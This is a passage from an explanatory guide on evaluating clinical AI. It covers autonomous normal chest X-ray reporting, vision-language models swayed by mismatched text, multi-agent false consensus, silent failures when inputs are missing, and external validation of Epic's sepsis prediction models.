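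Full recovery is also easier with these texts than it would be with images, because the emergency was already described in words. If HuatuoGPT-Vision had read the X-rays a second time, it would probably have found few of the pneumothoraces that it could not find when asked. Software with a fixed list of findings has the same limit. Oxipit's CT product compares the radiologist's final report with the scan, but it can only flag discrepancies in findings it can detect.

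### Software that signs off X-rays as normal

Some products have the opposite task. Oxipit's ChestLink looks for adult chest X-rays with no abnormality and reports them without a radiologist reading the film. Sectra (2026), which bought Oxipit in April, says the product is certified for sale in the European Economic Area. To call an X-ray normal, the software has to rule out every finding that would matter to the patient. Missing a tumour is therefore an error for ChestLink, though it would not be for software designed only to detect a pneumothorax.

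Developers can reduce such errors by having the software sign off only the films it is most confident about. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool this way on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. The tool classified 130 films as normal, but 10 of them had an abnormality, which was critical in one case. Its sensitivity for abnormal films was 99.1%, but it correctly cleared only 28% of the normal films, or 7.8% of all films.

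The tool had a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' own radiology reports. This gap overstates the tool's advantage, because it reached that sensitivity by also sending 309 of the 429 normal films for review. Radiologists may also have seen minor abnormalities and left them out of their reports because the findings did not matter for that patient.

A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), measured the trade-off at several thresholds. Of its 1,961 patients, 1,231 had a film with a relevant finding and 730 did not. The numbers of missed films below are calculated from the sensitivities.

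| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Films with a relevant finding missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | about 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | about 25 |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more films but adds about 11 misses. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses, which looks like a poor trade-off.

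The researchers also set the tool to the same sensitivity as the radiology reports, 87.2%. It was still less safe, with 27 critical misses compared with 14 for the reports. HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray* quotes Plesner on the likely reason, which is that radiologists interpret findings in light of the clinical situation and the AI does not. He concluded that an automated normal report has to be more sensitive than a radiologist's. In this study, the tool's rate of critical misses was no higher than that of the reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

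Larger studies exist, but the summary figures are hard to rely on. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8% (confidence interval 53.0% to 99.7%). They rated the certainty of the evidence as low, yet concluded that the technology is ready for clinical use. They reconstructed the counts for most of the studies from published percentages, and some of the results look wrong. Their table implies that about 87% of the films in one Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, were normal, but that study reports 29%.

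The review team itself ran the largest trial on live films in that review, which covered 575,549 screening X-rays in Moscow. The software sorted 54.8% of them as normal and missed 290 abnormal films, for a stated sensitivity of 99.9%. But the table shows no false alarms and lists 45% of the films as abnormal, although the usual rate given in the review is 1% to 20%. The team may have counted as abnormal every film that the software passed to a radiologist. If only 5% of the films were truly abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 99.0%, with ten times the stated miss rate.

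A high negative predictive value (the share of cleared patients who do not have the disease) can be equally misleading. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department sample in which the negative predictive value for pneumothorax was 99.7%. Only 4 of the 346 patients had a pneumothorax, and the software missed one of them. Anyone buying a product that signs off normal films should ask for its sensitivity for each dangerous finding and the number of cases used to calculate it.

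The buyer should also ask what "normal" means. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, write that the profession has no agreed definition. A film with old, stable scarring may be unremarkable for an elderly patient with lung disease but not for a healthy 20-year-old. They add that autonomous reporting is not currently legal in the UK, where a human must sign the report. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a less drastic arrangement at a clinic in Singapore, where doctors can act at once on a film that the software classifies as normal, and a radiologist still reports it by the next day.

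A patient may need further tests even when a "normal" result is correct. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear.

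## Deciding whether to give the system more inputs

If a hospital finds that a product lacks important evidence, it can look for a system that also takes in that evidence, restrict the product to decisions the missing evidence would not change, or leave a clinician to combine the product's output with all the other evidence.

For the ECG software, missing findings matter mainly in unflagged patients, as the earlier calculation showed. The hospital could therefore act on flags and draw no conclusion from the absence of one. It would find some patients sooner but would not avoid any scans, and avoiding scans may have been the reason it bought the software.

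A clinician can combine the system's output with other evidence about the patient without a new product. This works only if she has that evidence in front of her and gives it the right weight.

### The argument for wider inputs

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Patient, Many Contexts* for systems that take in far more inputs. They want to prevent *contextual errors*, outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are wrong because context is missing or misunderstood. In one of their examples, a patient comes to an emergency department with severe symptoms and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. Advice to book the appointment looks reasonable, but the patient may live far from the clinic, have no childcare or be unable to take time off work.

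Their proposed remedy is context switching, in which one model adjusts its reasoning during use, without retraining. It would adapt in several ways:

- **Specialty.** A neurologist and a lung specialist may each look for a disease of their own organ. A model that draws on both fields could suggest one disease that explains all the symptoms.
- **Place and population.** The model would take account of local disease rates, guidelines and resources. It might recommend admission where follow-up care is hard to reach.
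- **The person using it.** It would write differently for a specialist and for a patient with little medical knowledge.
- **Available data.** It might classify a tumour from biopsy slides when it has them, and from laboratory values and notes when it doesn't.

Li and colleagues present this as a vision, later published as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, and report no experiments. Their own examples show how hard it would be to achieve. If nobody has recorded that a patient lacks childcare, no extra channel will contain that information, and the system has to ask for it. Adapting to place can also cause the errors it is meant to prevent. Zech's pneumonia models adapted to place, in a sense, by identifying the hospital and using its pneumonia rate, and they performed worse in Indiana.

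Some evidence suggests that a system can make good use of a long record. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a system answered treatment questions from years of notes on patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Its error rate was within the range of disagreement between expert oncologists. Giving the model the whole record worked no better than giving it selected passages, but performance improved when the researchers added written protocols for clinical reasoning. On the longest records, the protocols helped only if the system carried them out step by step, planning and gathering evidence as it went.

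### What another channel adds

Baydili and colleagues write that a system combining several kinds of data must add something to the best single-channel test and must still work when data are missing. The word "best" matters because almost anything looks useful beside a weak channel. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.632 from chest X-rays alone, 0.825 from health records alone and 0.835 from both. The combined model is far ahead of the X-ray model but only 0.010 ahead of the record model. (The gain over records was larger, from 0.807 to 0.857, on a measure that lets the model withhold its least certain answers.)

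Adding a third type of input may barely improve performance. In *MoMA* (2025), adding laboratory values to text and X-rays raised the score for grading chest injuries from 0.834 to 0.836, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An extra input can still be useful as a backup. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) found limited and inconsistent gains from adding scans and gene-activity data to clinical information about lung and kidney cancer. But when the most important clinical facts were missing, the scans and gene-activity data made up for part of the loss.

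Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction*, tested an added input on new patients at two hospitals in San Diego. An existing model used health records to predict which intensive care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Lu and Nemati built a version that also used the latest chest X-ray, and asked physicians for their own predictions.

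| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.752 | 73.9% | 36.8% | 13.9% |
| Records and X-ray | 0.860 | 39.1% | 83.1% | 24.3% |
| Physicians | Not applicable | 21.4% | 96.1% | 25.0% |

Adding the X-ray was clearly worthwhile as judged by AUROC. But at the thresholds fixed in advance, the wider model missed more than half of the cases in which the patient later needed a ventilator, while the record model missed about a quarter. Lu and Nemati had chosen thresholds that gave about 60% sensitivity on earlier patients, but neither model stayed near 60% on the new ones. With a lower threshold, the wider model might have caught as many cases as the record model with fewer false alarms. A hospital should ask for the specificity of both models at the same sensitivity, which Lu and Nemati do not report.

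The numbers are also small and somewhat puzzling. Lu and Nemati describe 14 stays in which the patient needed a ventilator and 233 in which they did not. The models' sensitivities cannot come from 14 cases, but they match 17 and 9 out of 23. The models and the physicians therefore seem to have faced different sets of cases, so their results can only be compared loosely. Even so, the physicians identified only 3 of the 14, with a median confidence of 8 out of 10, so a hospital shouldn't assume that clinicians combine the evidence well. The study also left out patients with no recent X-ray, so it didn't test the wider model on them.

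### When the text overrides the image

Adding an input can make a system's decisions worse. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays, each with its accompanying text, from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. Half the X-rays had no abnormal finding, and half showed one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The models had to classify each X-ray as normal or abnormal. The researchers then removed the text or the image, or replaced one of them with the text or image of a patient who had the opposite label.

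| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray with its own text | 83% | 83% |
| Text alone | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray alone | 67% | 68% |
| X-ray with the opposite patient's text | 18% | 17% |
| Text with the opposite patient's X-ray | 82% | 82% |

With the wrong text, all eight models scored between 17% and 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the last row, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the original label, so the high score of 82% is a bad sign. It means that a completely different X-ray rarely changed the answer. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. Restrepo and colleagues report that the wrong text overturned 62% of GPT-5's correct answers, though the accuracies in the table imply at least 78%.

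These two models also fail the test of added value, because adding the X-ray to the text did not improve their performance.

The result is less damning than it first appears. The labels came from radiologists' reports, and the study calls the accompanying text the clinical history in some places and the report in others. If the text included the radiologist's findings, it contained the answer, and relying on it was reasonable for a model that could read only 67% of the X-rays correctly. On these figures, GPT-5 would do better with the X-ray alone only if more than about a quarter of patients had the wrong text.

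The harm is concentrated in patients whose report doesn't match their X-ray. If staff file a normal report under the name of someone with fluid around the lungs, a second reader that looked at the X-ray could catch the mistake. But a model that follows the text will repeat it, and a yes-or-no answer won't show that the report and the X-ray conflict.

Irrelevant text harmed the stronger models' accuracy much less. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports, such as those for a knee X-ray and a brain scan. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84%, while LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used questions without a patient history and reports that four systems kept about half of their originally correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the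 opposite label.

Newer models have the same weakness. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 chest X-rays with 12 possible answers. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the true finding and picked a plausible false one. The team prepared accurate and misleading versions of the accompanying material.

| Text supplied to GPT-5.5 with the X-ray | Correct with accurate text | Correct with misleading text |
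|---|---|---|
| Reason for the request | 37.1% | 27.9% |
| Report of an earlier X-ray | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 70.8% | 10.8% |

GPT-5.5 was correct 30.4% of the time from the X-ray alone. Accurate text helped, so removing all text would also lose that benefit. But the accurate preliminary note came from the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, so it largely supplied the answer. Someone who read only that note would have done better than the model did with both the note and the X-ray.

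Across the ten models, misleading text overturned an average of 45.6% to 78.1% of the answers that had been right from the image alone, depending on the kind of text. Misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, overturned 35.7% to 61.7%. About three-quarters of the answers overturned by text changed to the false finding it suggested, compared with 17.6% of those overturned by images. Misleading text therefore seems to lead the models to a specific wrong answer, while misleading images mostly make their answers less reliable. Some of the original correct answers were probably unreliable anyway. GPT-5.5 got 73 answers (30.4%) right from the image alone, and guessing would produce about 20. The models also had to pick one of the 12 options, so they could not report that the image and text disagreed.

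Models can also ignore correct text. In *HealthContradict*, two small language models answered health questions with and without accompanying text. Llama 3.1 kept a wrong answer despite correct text in 66.5% of cases, and abandoned a right answer because of misleading text in 58.7%. A model that ignored all accompanying text would do well on a test that used only misleading text, so hospitals need to test with both correct and misleading text.

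One safeguard is to record the software's answer from the image before it receives any text, then send the case to a person if the text changes that answer. This requires software that reads images well. If GPT-5 had read the images and the text separately, with accuracies of 67% and 83% and independent errors, the two answers would have differed for about 39% of patients.

### Agreement among several models

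Developers can also give several copies of a language model different roles, such as radiologist and surgeon, and have them confer. Li and colleagues suggest this kind of design for context switching. The value of a unanimous answer depends on whether the copies check the evidence separately, though clinicians may find it persuasive either way. Suppose three readers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if two of them copy the first.

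Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for copying and similar faults in 14,400 runs of six medical multi-agent systems on six sets of medical questions, three of which included images. Another language model audited the discussions as they happened.

| Fault | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A model repeats its first view without going back to the evidence | 98.4% |
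| A model gives a generic answer without the expertise of its role | 42.7% |
| The final answer relies on a model's assigned role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| A model states something that the case doesn't support | 16.6% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one pathology case, the first model chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. Later models built on that description and all agreed on a wrong answer. In another case, a minority spotted enlarged fluid spaces in a brain scan, but the summary kept the two-vote majority's reading that they were normal.

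The 98.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because one repetition anywhere in a discussion counts and the repeated view may be correct. The auditor also overcounted, since medical experts confirmed only 152 of the 200 flagged faults they checked. The accuracy results are a more direct reason not to buy such a system on trust. Conferring improved on a single model's score in some combinations of model and question set, but lowered it in many where the single model was already strong. A vendor should therefore report how one copy of the model performs alone, and the screen should show clinicians which models disagreed and why.

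### When a channel is missing

A system with more inputs will often run with some of them missing. In the data used for *MoE-Health* (2025), only 37.4% of hospital admissions had every kind of data the model could use. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) sets out a sensible plan for testing a system with all inputs present, then with one or more missing, then with one corrupted. The swapped texts above are an example of corruption.

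A fall in average accuracy doesn't show whether anyone could notice the new errors. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find out. They apply it to a model that uses an ECG and an echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound) to estimate ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that each beat pumps out. An ejection fraction of 40% or less is the cut-off for one type of heart failure.

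1. Run the finished model on every patient with both channels, then with each one blanked out. Don't retrain it, because the aim is to see what the installed product would do.
2. For each channel, subtract the average error with both channels from the average error without that channel. The difference is what the channel contributes.
3. Sort the predictions. A *correct* prediction is on the right side of the cut-off and close to the true value. An *imprecise* one is on the right side but far from the true value. A *critical* error is on the wrong side, so it flips the decision.
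4. Take the patients whose predictions moved to the wrong side when the channel disappeared, and measure how far each prediction is from the cut-off. If the distance is less than a chosen margin, the failure is loud. Otherwise it is silent.

In this example, a patient's true ejection fraction is 35%. Bui and colleagues give no values for "close" or for the margin, so the example uses five percentage points for both.

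| Channels | Prediction | Error | Distance from the cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG and echocardiogram | 37% | 2 points | 3 points | Correct |
| ECG only | 22% | 13 points | 18 points | Imprecise |
| ECG only | 41% | 6 points | 1 point | Critical and loud |
| ECG only | 55% | 20 points | 15 points | Critical and silent |

The prediction of 41% is closer to the true value of 35% than the prediction of 22% is, but only the 41% changes the decision. A monitoring program doesn't have the true value, but it can still flag 41% for review because it is so near the cut-off. A prediction of 55% would look just like a correct result for a patient whose heart pumps well.

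The share of failures that count as silent depends on the margin. With a margin of 20 points, the 55% prediction would no longer count as a silent failure, but staff would have to check every prediction between 20% and 60%. A vendor that quotes a silent-failure rate should therefore also state the margin and the share of all patients who would need a second look.

Bui and colleagues tried the model on records from one American academic hospital. Of 7,243 echocardiogram studies, 6,324 had a usable ejection fraction and an ECG from the same patient at some point, but only 1,678 had an ECG within 24 hours of the scan. Requiring the scan and the ECG to fall within a hospital admission left 1,208, of which the test used 245. So even a project designed to study missing channels could use only a sixth of its scans, and those came from patients who were probably sicker than people who have an ECG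 at a clinic.

| Channels at the time of testing | Average error | AUROC for an ejection fraction of 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| ECG and echocardiogram | 10.28 points | 0.766 |
| ECG only | 18.57 points | 0.693 |
| Echocardiogram only | 15.13 points | 0.750 |

Without the echocardiogram, the average error nearly doubled. When errors average more than 18 points, a margin of a few points will probably let many critical errors through. AUROC fell less sharply, so part of the error may come from blanking out a channel and thereby shifting everyone's predictions in the same direction. These figures come from a single run.

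Bui and colleagues blanked out channels instead of training a separate model for each, so the ECG-only row doesn't show how well a dedicated ECG model could perform. They mention that Attia's ECG model reached an AUROC of 0.93 for an ejection fraction of 35% or less, though the comparison is rough because the patients and cut-off were different. Still, a hospital that already had a narrow product with that record would want a better reason to replace it than this model's AUROC of 0.766 with both channels.

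The study's only silent-failure rates come from synthetic data. About 31% of the critical errors caused by removing the simulated echocardiogram were silent, as were 32% of those caused by removing the simulated ECG. The echocardiogram contributed about three times as much accuracy, yet its loss was no harder to notice. Bui and colleagues built the relationships between channels into the data, so the rates show that the method can measure silent failures, but not how common they would be in real patients. The researchers had not yet produced the patient-by-patient results needed to calculate rates from the hospital data.

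A product that reads both ECGs and scans would probably run on the breathless woman's ECG alone, because last year's scan is at another hospital. The software can check whether a scan has arrived, so it doesn't need to use the margin to detect that one is missing. The hospital could require the product to switch to an ECG-only model that the vendor has tested separately, or to withhold its answer and refer her to a clinician. If the vendor offers neither option, the hospital would do better to keep its existing ECG software and have a doctor phone for the scan report.

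## Validating the system outside the place where it was built

A vendor's accuracy figures reflect the patients, equipment and practices of particular hospitals. *External validation* tests a finished model on patients from places or times that its developers did not use, and *local validation* does this at the hospital that intends to use the system. To validate the ECG software locally, a hospital would run it on its own breathless patients and find out which of them had heart failure.

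The main example is a pair of sepsis models from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software. The models recalculate every patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Independent researchers have reported AUROCs for them ranging from 0.47 to 0.94. Much of that range comes from differences in how the researchers designed their studies.

### Designing the study

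The hospital should settle five things before anyone looks at the results.

1. Include every eligible patient from a set period, in order of arrival. A study that keeps only patients with clear diagnoses and complete records leaves out the hard cases.
2. Decide who had the disease using evidence the software never received. For the ECG software, this could be a heart ultrasound and a cardiologist's diagnosis. Unflagged patients need the scan too, or the study cannot count those the software missed.
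3. Compare the software with clinicians who have the full chart. A cardiologist who sees only the tracing knows less than the emergency doctor who has examined the patient's legs.
4. Count only predictions made before clinicians acted. A warning that arrives after the doctor has started treatment is usually too late to help.
5. Fix the alert threshold in advance. Anyone who picks it afterwards can choose the one that happened to suit those patients.

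*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) shows the value of setting targets early. The researchers aimed for a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. Because they had set these targets, readers could see that the alert fell short on sensitivity, at 76%, although its false-positive rate was better than the target.

### A reference standard with the same blind spot

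Suppose the hospital skips the ultrasound scans and asks a cardiologist to read the same tracings instead. Some patients with heart failure have tracings that look normal to both the cardiologist and the software, and the study would count each of them as a correct negative.

Suppose that, in the invented group of 1,000 patients, the cardiologist calls the tracing abnormal for all 80 patients the software correctly flagged, 2 of the 20 it missed, and 60 of its 90 false alarms.

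| Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound and diagnosis | 80 of 100 (80%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| Cardiologist reading the same tracing | 140 of 142 (99%) | 828 of 858 (97%) | 140 of 170 (82%) |

The software's output is identical in both rows, but in the second, 18 missed patients are no longer counted as errors and 60 false alarms are counted as correct. A larger study would produce the same misleading figures with narrower confidence intervals.

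Sepsis has no single test that could serve as the ultrasound does here, so researchers usually have a program search the records for signs of it. A common definition, Sepsis-3, requires failing organs and a suspected infection, which the program identifies from orders for cultures (laboratory tests for microbes) and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated therefore counts as not having it, and the study records a correct negative if the model misses her sepsis and a false alarm if it detects it.

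In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested how much the definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance. They ran Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 patient encounters in one Massachusetts health system, without showing clinicians the scores, and applied three definitions to the same patients. The last two columns of the table below use thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

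| Definition and its main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients count as septic under SEP-1. A vendor could truthfully quote any of the three AUROCs.

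The warning times depend on how the onset of sepsis is defined. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. If that holds beyond those eight cases, a warning 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 often comes later than a doctor reading the whole chart would have started antibiotics.

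Expert review is slower but avoids some of these problems. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) used sepsis cases that a team of specialists had confirmed at the time. A hospital without such a team could have two clinicians read the full charts of a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients, without seeing the system's scores.

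### The first Epic model at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's first model at the University of Michigan on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital admissions. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With alerts at scores of 6 or more, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. The rounded results per 1,000 admissions are as follows:

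| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

An alert raised a patient's estimated risk of sepsis from 6.6% to about 12%. The absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%, so it gave staff little reassurance about unflagged patients.

The study also compared the model with what clinicians were already doing. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, which is about 5 per 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 patients flagged. Most of the other correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating promptly.

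Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how they defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

### Predictions made before clinicians acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) re-examined the first model at Michigan using 77,582 admissions, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) before the patient met the study's definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and changed only the cutoff.

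| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appeared accurate only when the evaluation included scores from after sepsis had begun. It did no better than chance before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

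One explanation for the drop in AUROC is that Epic's model, which used antibiotics as an input, was reflecting the clinicians' own suspicions. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that had no access to orders. When they counted only predictions made before the first order, its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so a good part of that drop probably comes from having less information early in a stay.

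In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson said that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients. These results don't rule that out. An alert that fires after a doctor orders a blood culture could still help if the result would otherwise go unread for hours, but accuracy figures don't measure that benefit.

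Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar problem in two Houston emergency departments. The first model's alerts had a positive predictive value of 7.6% for sepsis in the next six hours, and 31.4% for sepsis at any time in the hospital stay. Late alerts count as correct in the higher figure. In about half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

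### Why hospitals get different results

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the first model's results at nine hospitals in one network. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where about 12% of admissions involved sepsis, and highest at the two where 4% to 5% did.

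Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other illnesses of very sick patients. The sepsis rate does not fully explain the differences in performance, since a hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60 and another with 8.2% had 0.70. Nine hospitals are too few to show how much each factor contributes.

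Results vary within a hospital too. Dutta and colleagues found that the second model's AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The choice of patients can affect the AUROC as much as the model does. In the same study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. It is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia, and every pair ranked correctly raises the AUROC. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that plans to use the alerts mainly on its wards should ask for the AUROC among admitted patients.

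### The second Epic model

Epic released the second model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 encounters, which could take a small hospital a long time to collect.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested locally tuned versions of the model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. For each system, it reports results at the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. The last row is calculated from the paper's figures.

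| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The second model seems to be a real improvement over the first. On the same patients, the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second model's was higher in every system. The second model still performed well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted predictions only up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

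Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The researchers also worked out each threshold from the results themselves, so the 60% doesn't show how well a threshold would work on later patients. A hospital has to set its threshold on one group of patients and check it on a later one.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the scores are too variable. The study therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Clinicians had probably recognized many of these cases already, since the definition requires treatment orders, but the model gave no usable warning of them. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

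The second model was also in use during the study. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change and every site had already been using the first model's alerts.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores. They write that performance did not drop significantly when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis. Their results for cultures and antibiotics fit that claim, but when they stopped at the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose. This suggests that the comparison involved a sicker group of patients, which could explain some of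 the fall.

### Scoring patients and scoring predictions

Most of the figures above treat each hospital stay as one result, usually based on the patient's highest score. Researchers can instead treat every score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed within a set time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used both methods to evaluate the second model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in their preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

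| | AUROC by patient | AUROC by prediction | Positive predictive value by patient | Positive predictive value by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues, sepsis within 8 hours | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 4% |
| Wong and colleagues, Michigan, within 4 hours | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% | about 1.4% |
| Wong and colleagues, Emory, within 4 hours | 0.90 | 0.86 | 25% | about 4% |

A hypothetical example shows how the same scores can give such different results. A frail patient's score stays above the alert threshold for five days, and she develops sepsis at the end of the fifth. The model scores her every 15 minutes, so she has 480 scores. If the evaluation counts patients, she is one success, because the model flagged her before she developed sepsis. If it counts each prediction, and a prediction is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, the last 16 scores are correct and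 the other 464 are false alarms, a positive predictive value of 3%. Because her score was above the threshold the whole time, her nurse could not have used it to decide when to act.

A patient's highest score also depends on how many scores she receives. An alert that fired at random on 1% of scores would flag about 10% of patients with 11 scores each and 61% of patients with 93. Those were the median numbers of scores per patient at MetroHealth, which had the best AUROC, and Michigan, which had the worst. Real scores change gradually, so the true effect is smaller, but a model still has fewer chances to raise a false alarm during a short visit.

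This can bias a study in either direction. In Tuttle's data, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which made the model look better. In Kamran's data, patients without sepsis stayed 86 hours, while those with sepsis typically met the definition after five hours. That probably made the first model look worse and may help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

Scoring by prediction also depends on the researchers' choices. Both studies looked eight hours ahead, but Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 and Tuttle and colleagues got 0.62. Dutta's model was trained locally, which may explain part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so their model could not score higher just by predicting more sepsis soon after admission, when most of it begins.

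Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence the system while sepsis was developing. Wong and colleagues found that the same rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

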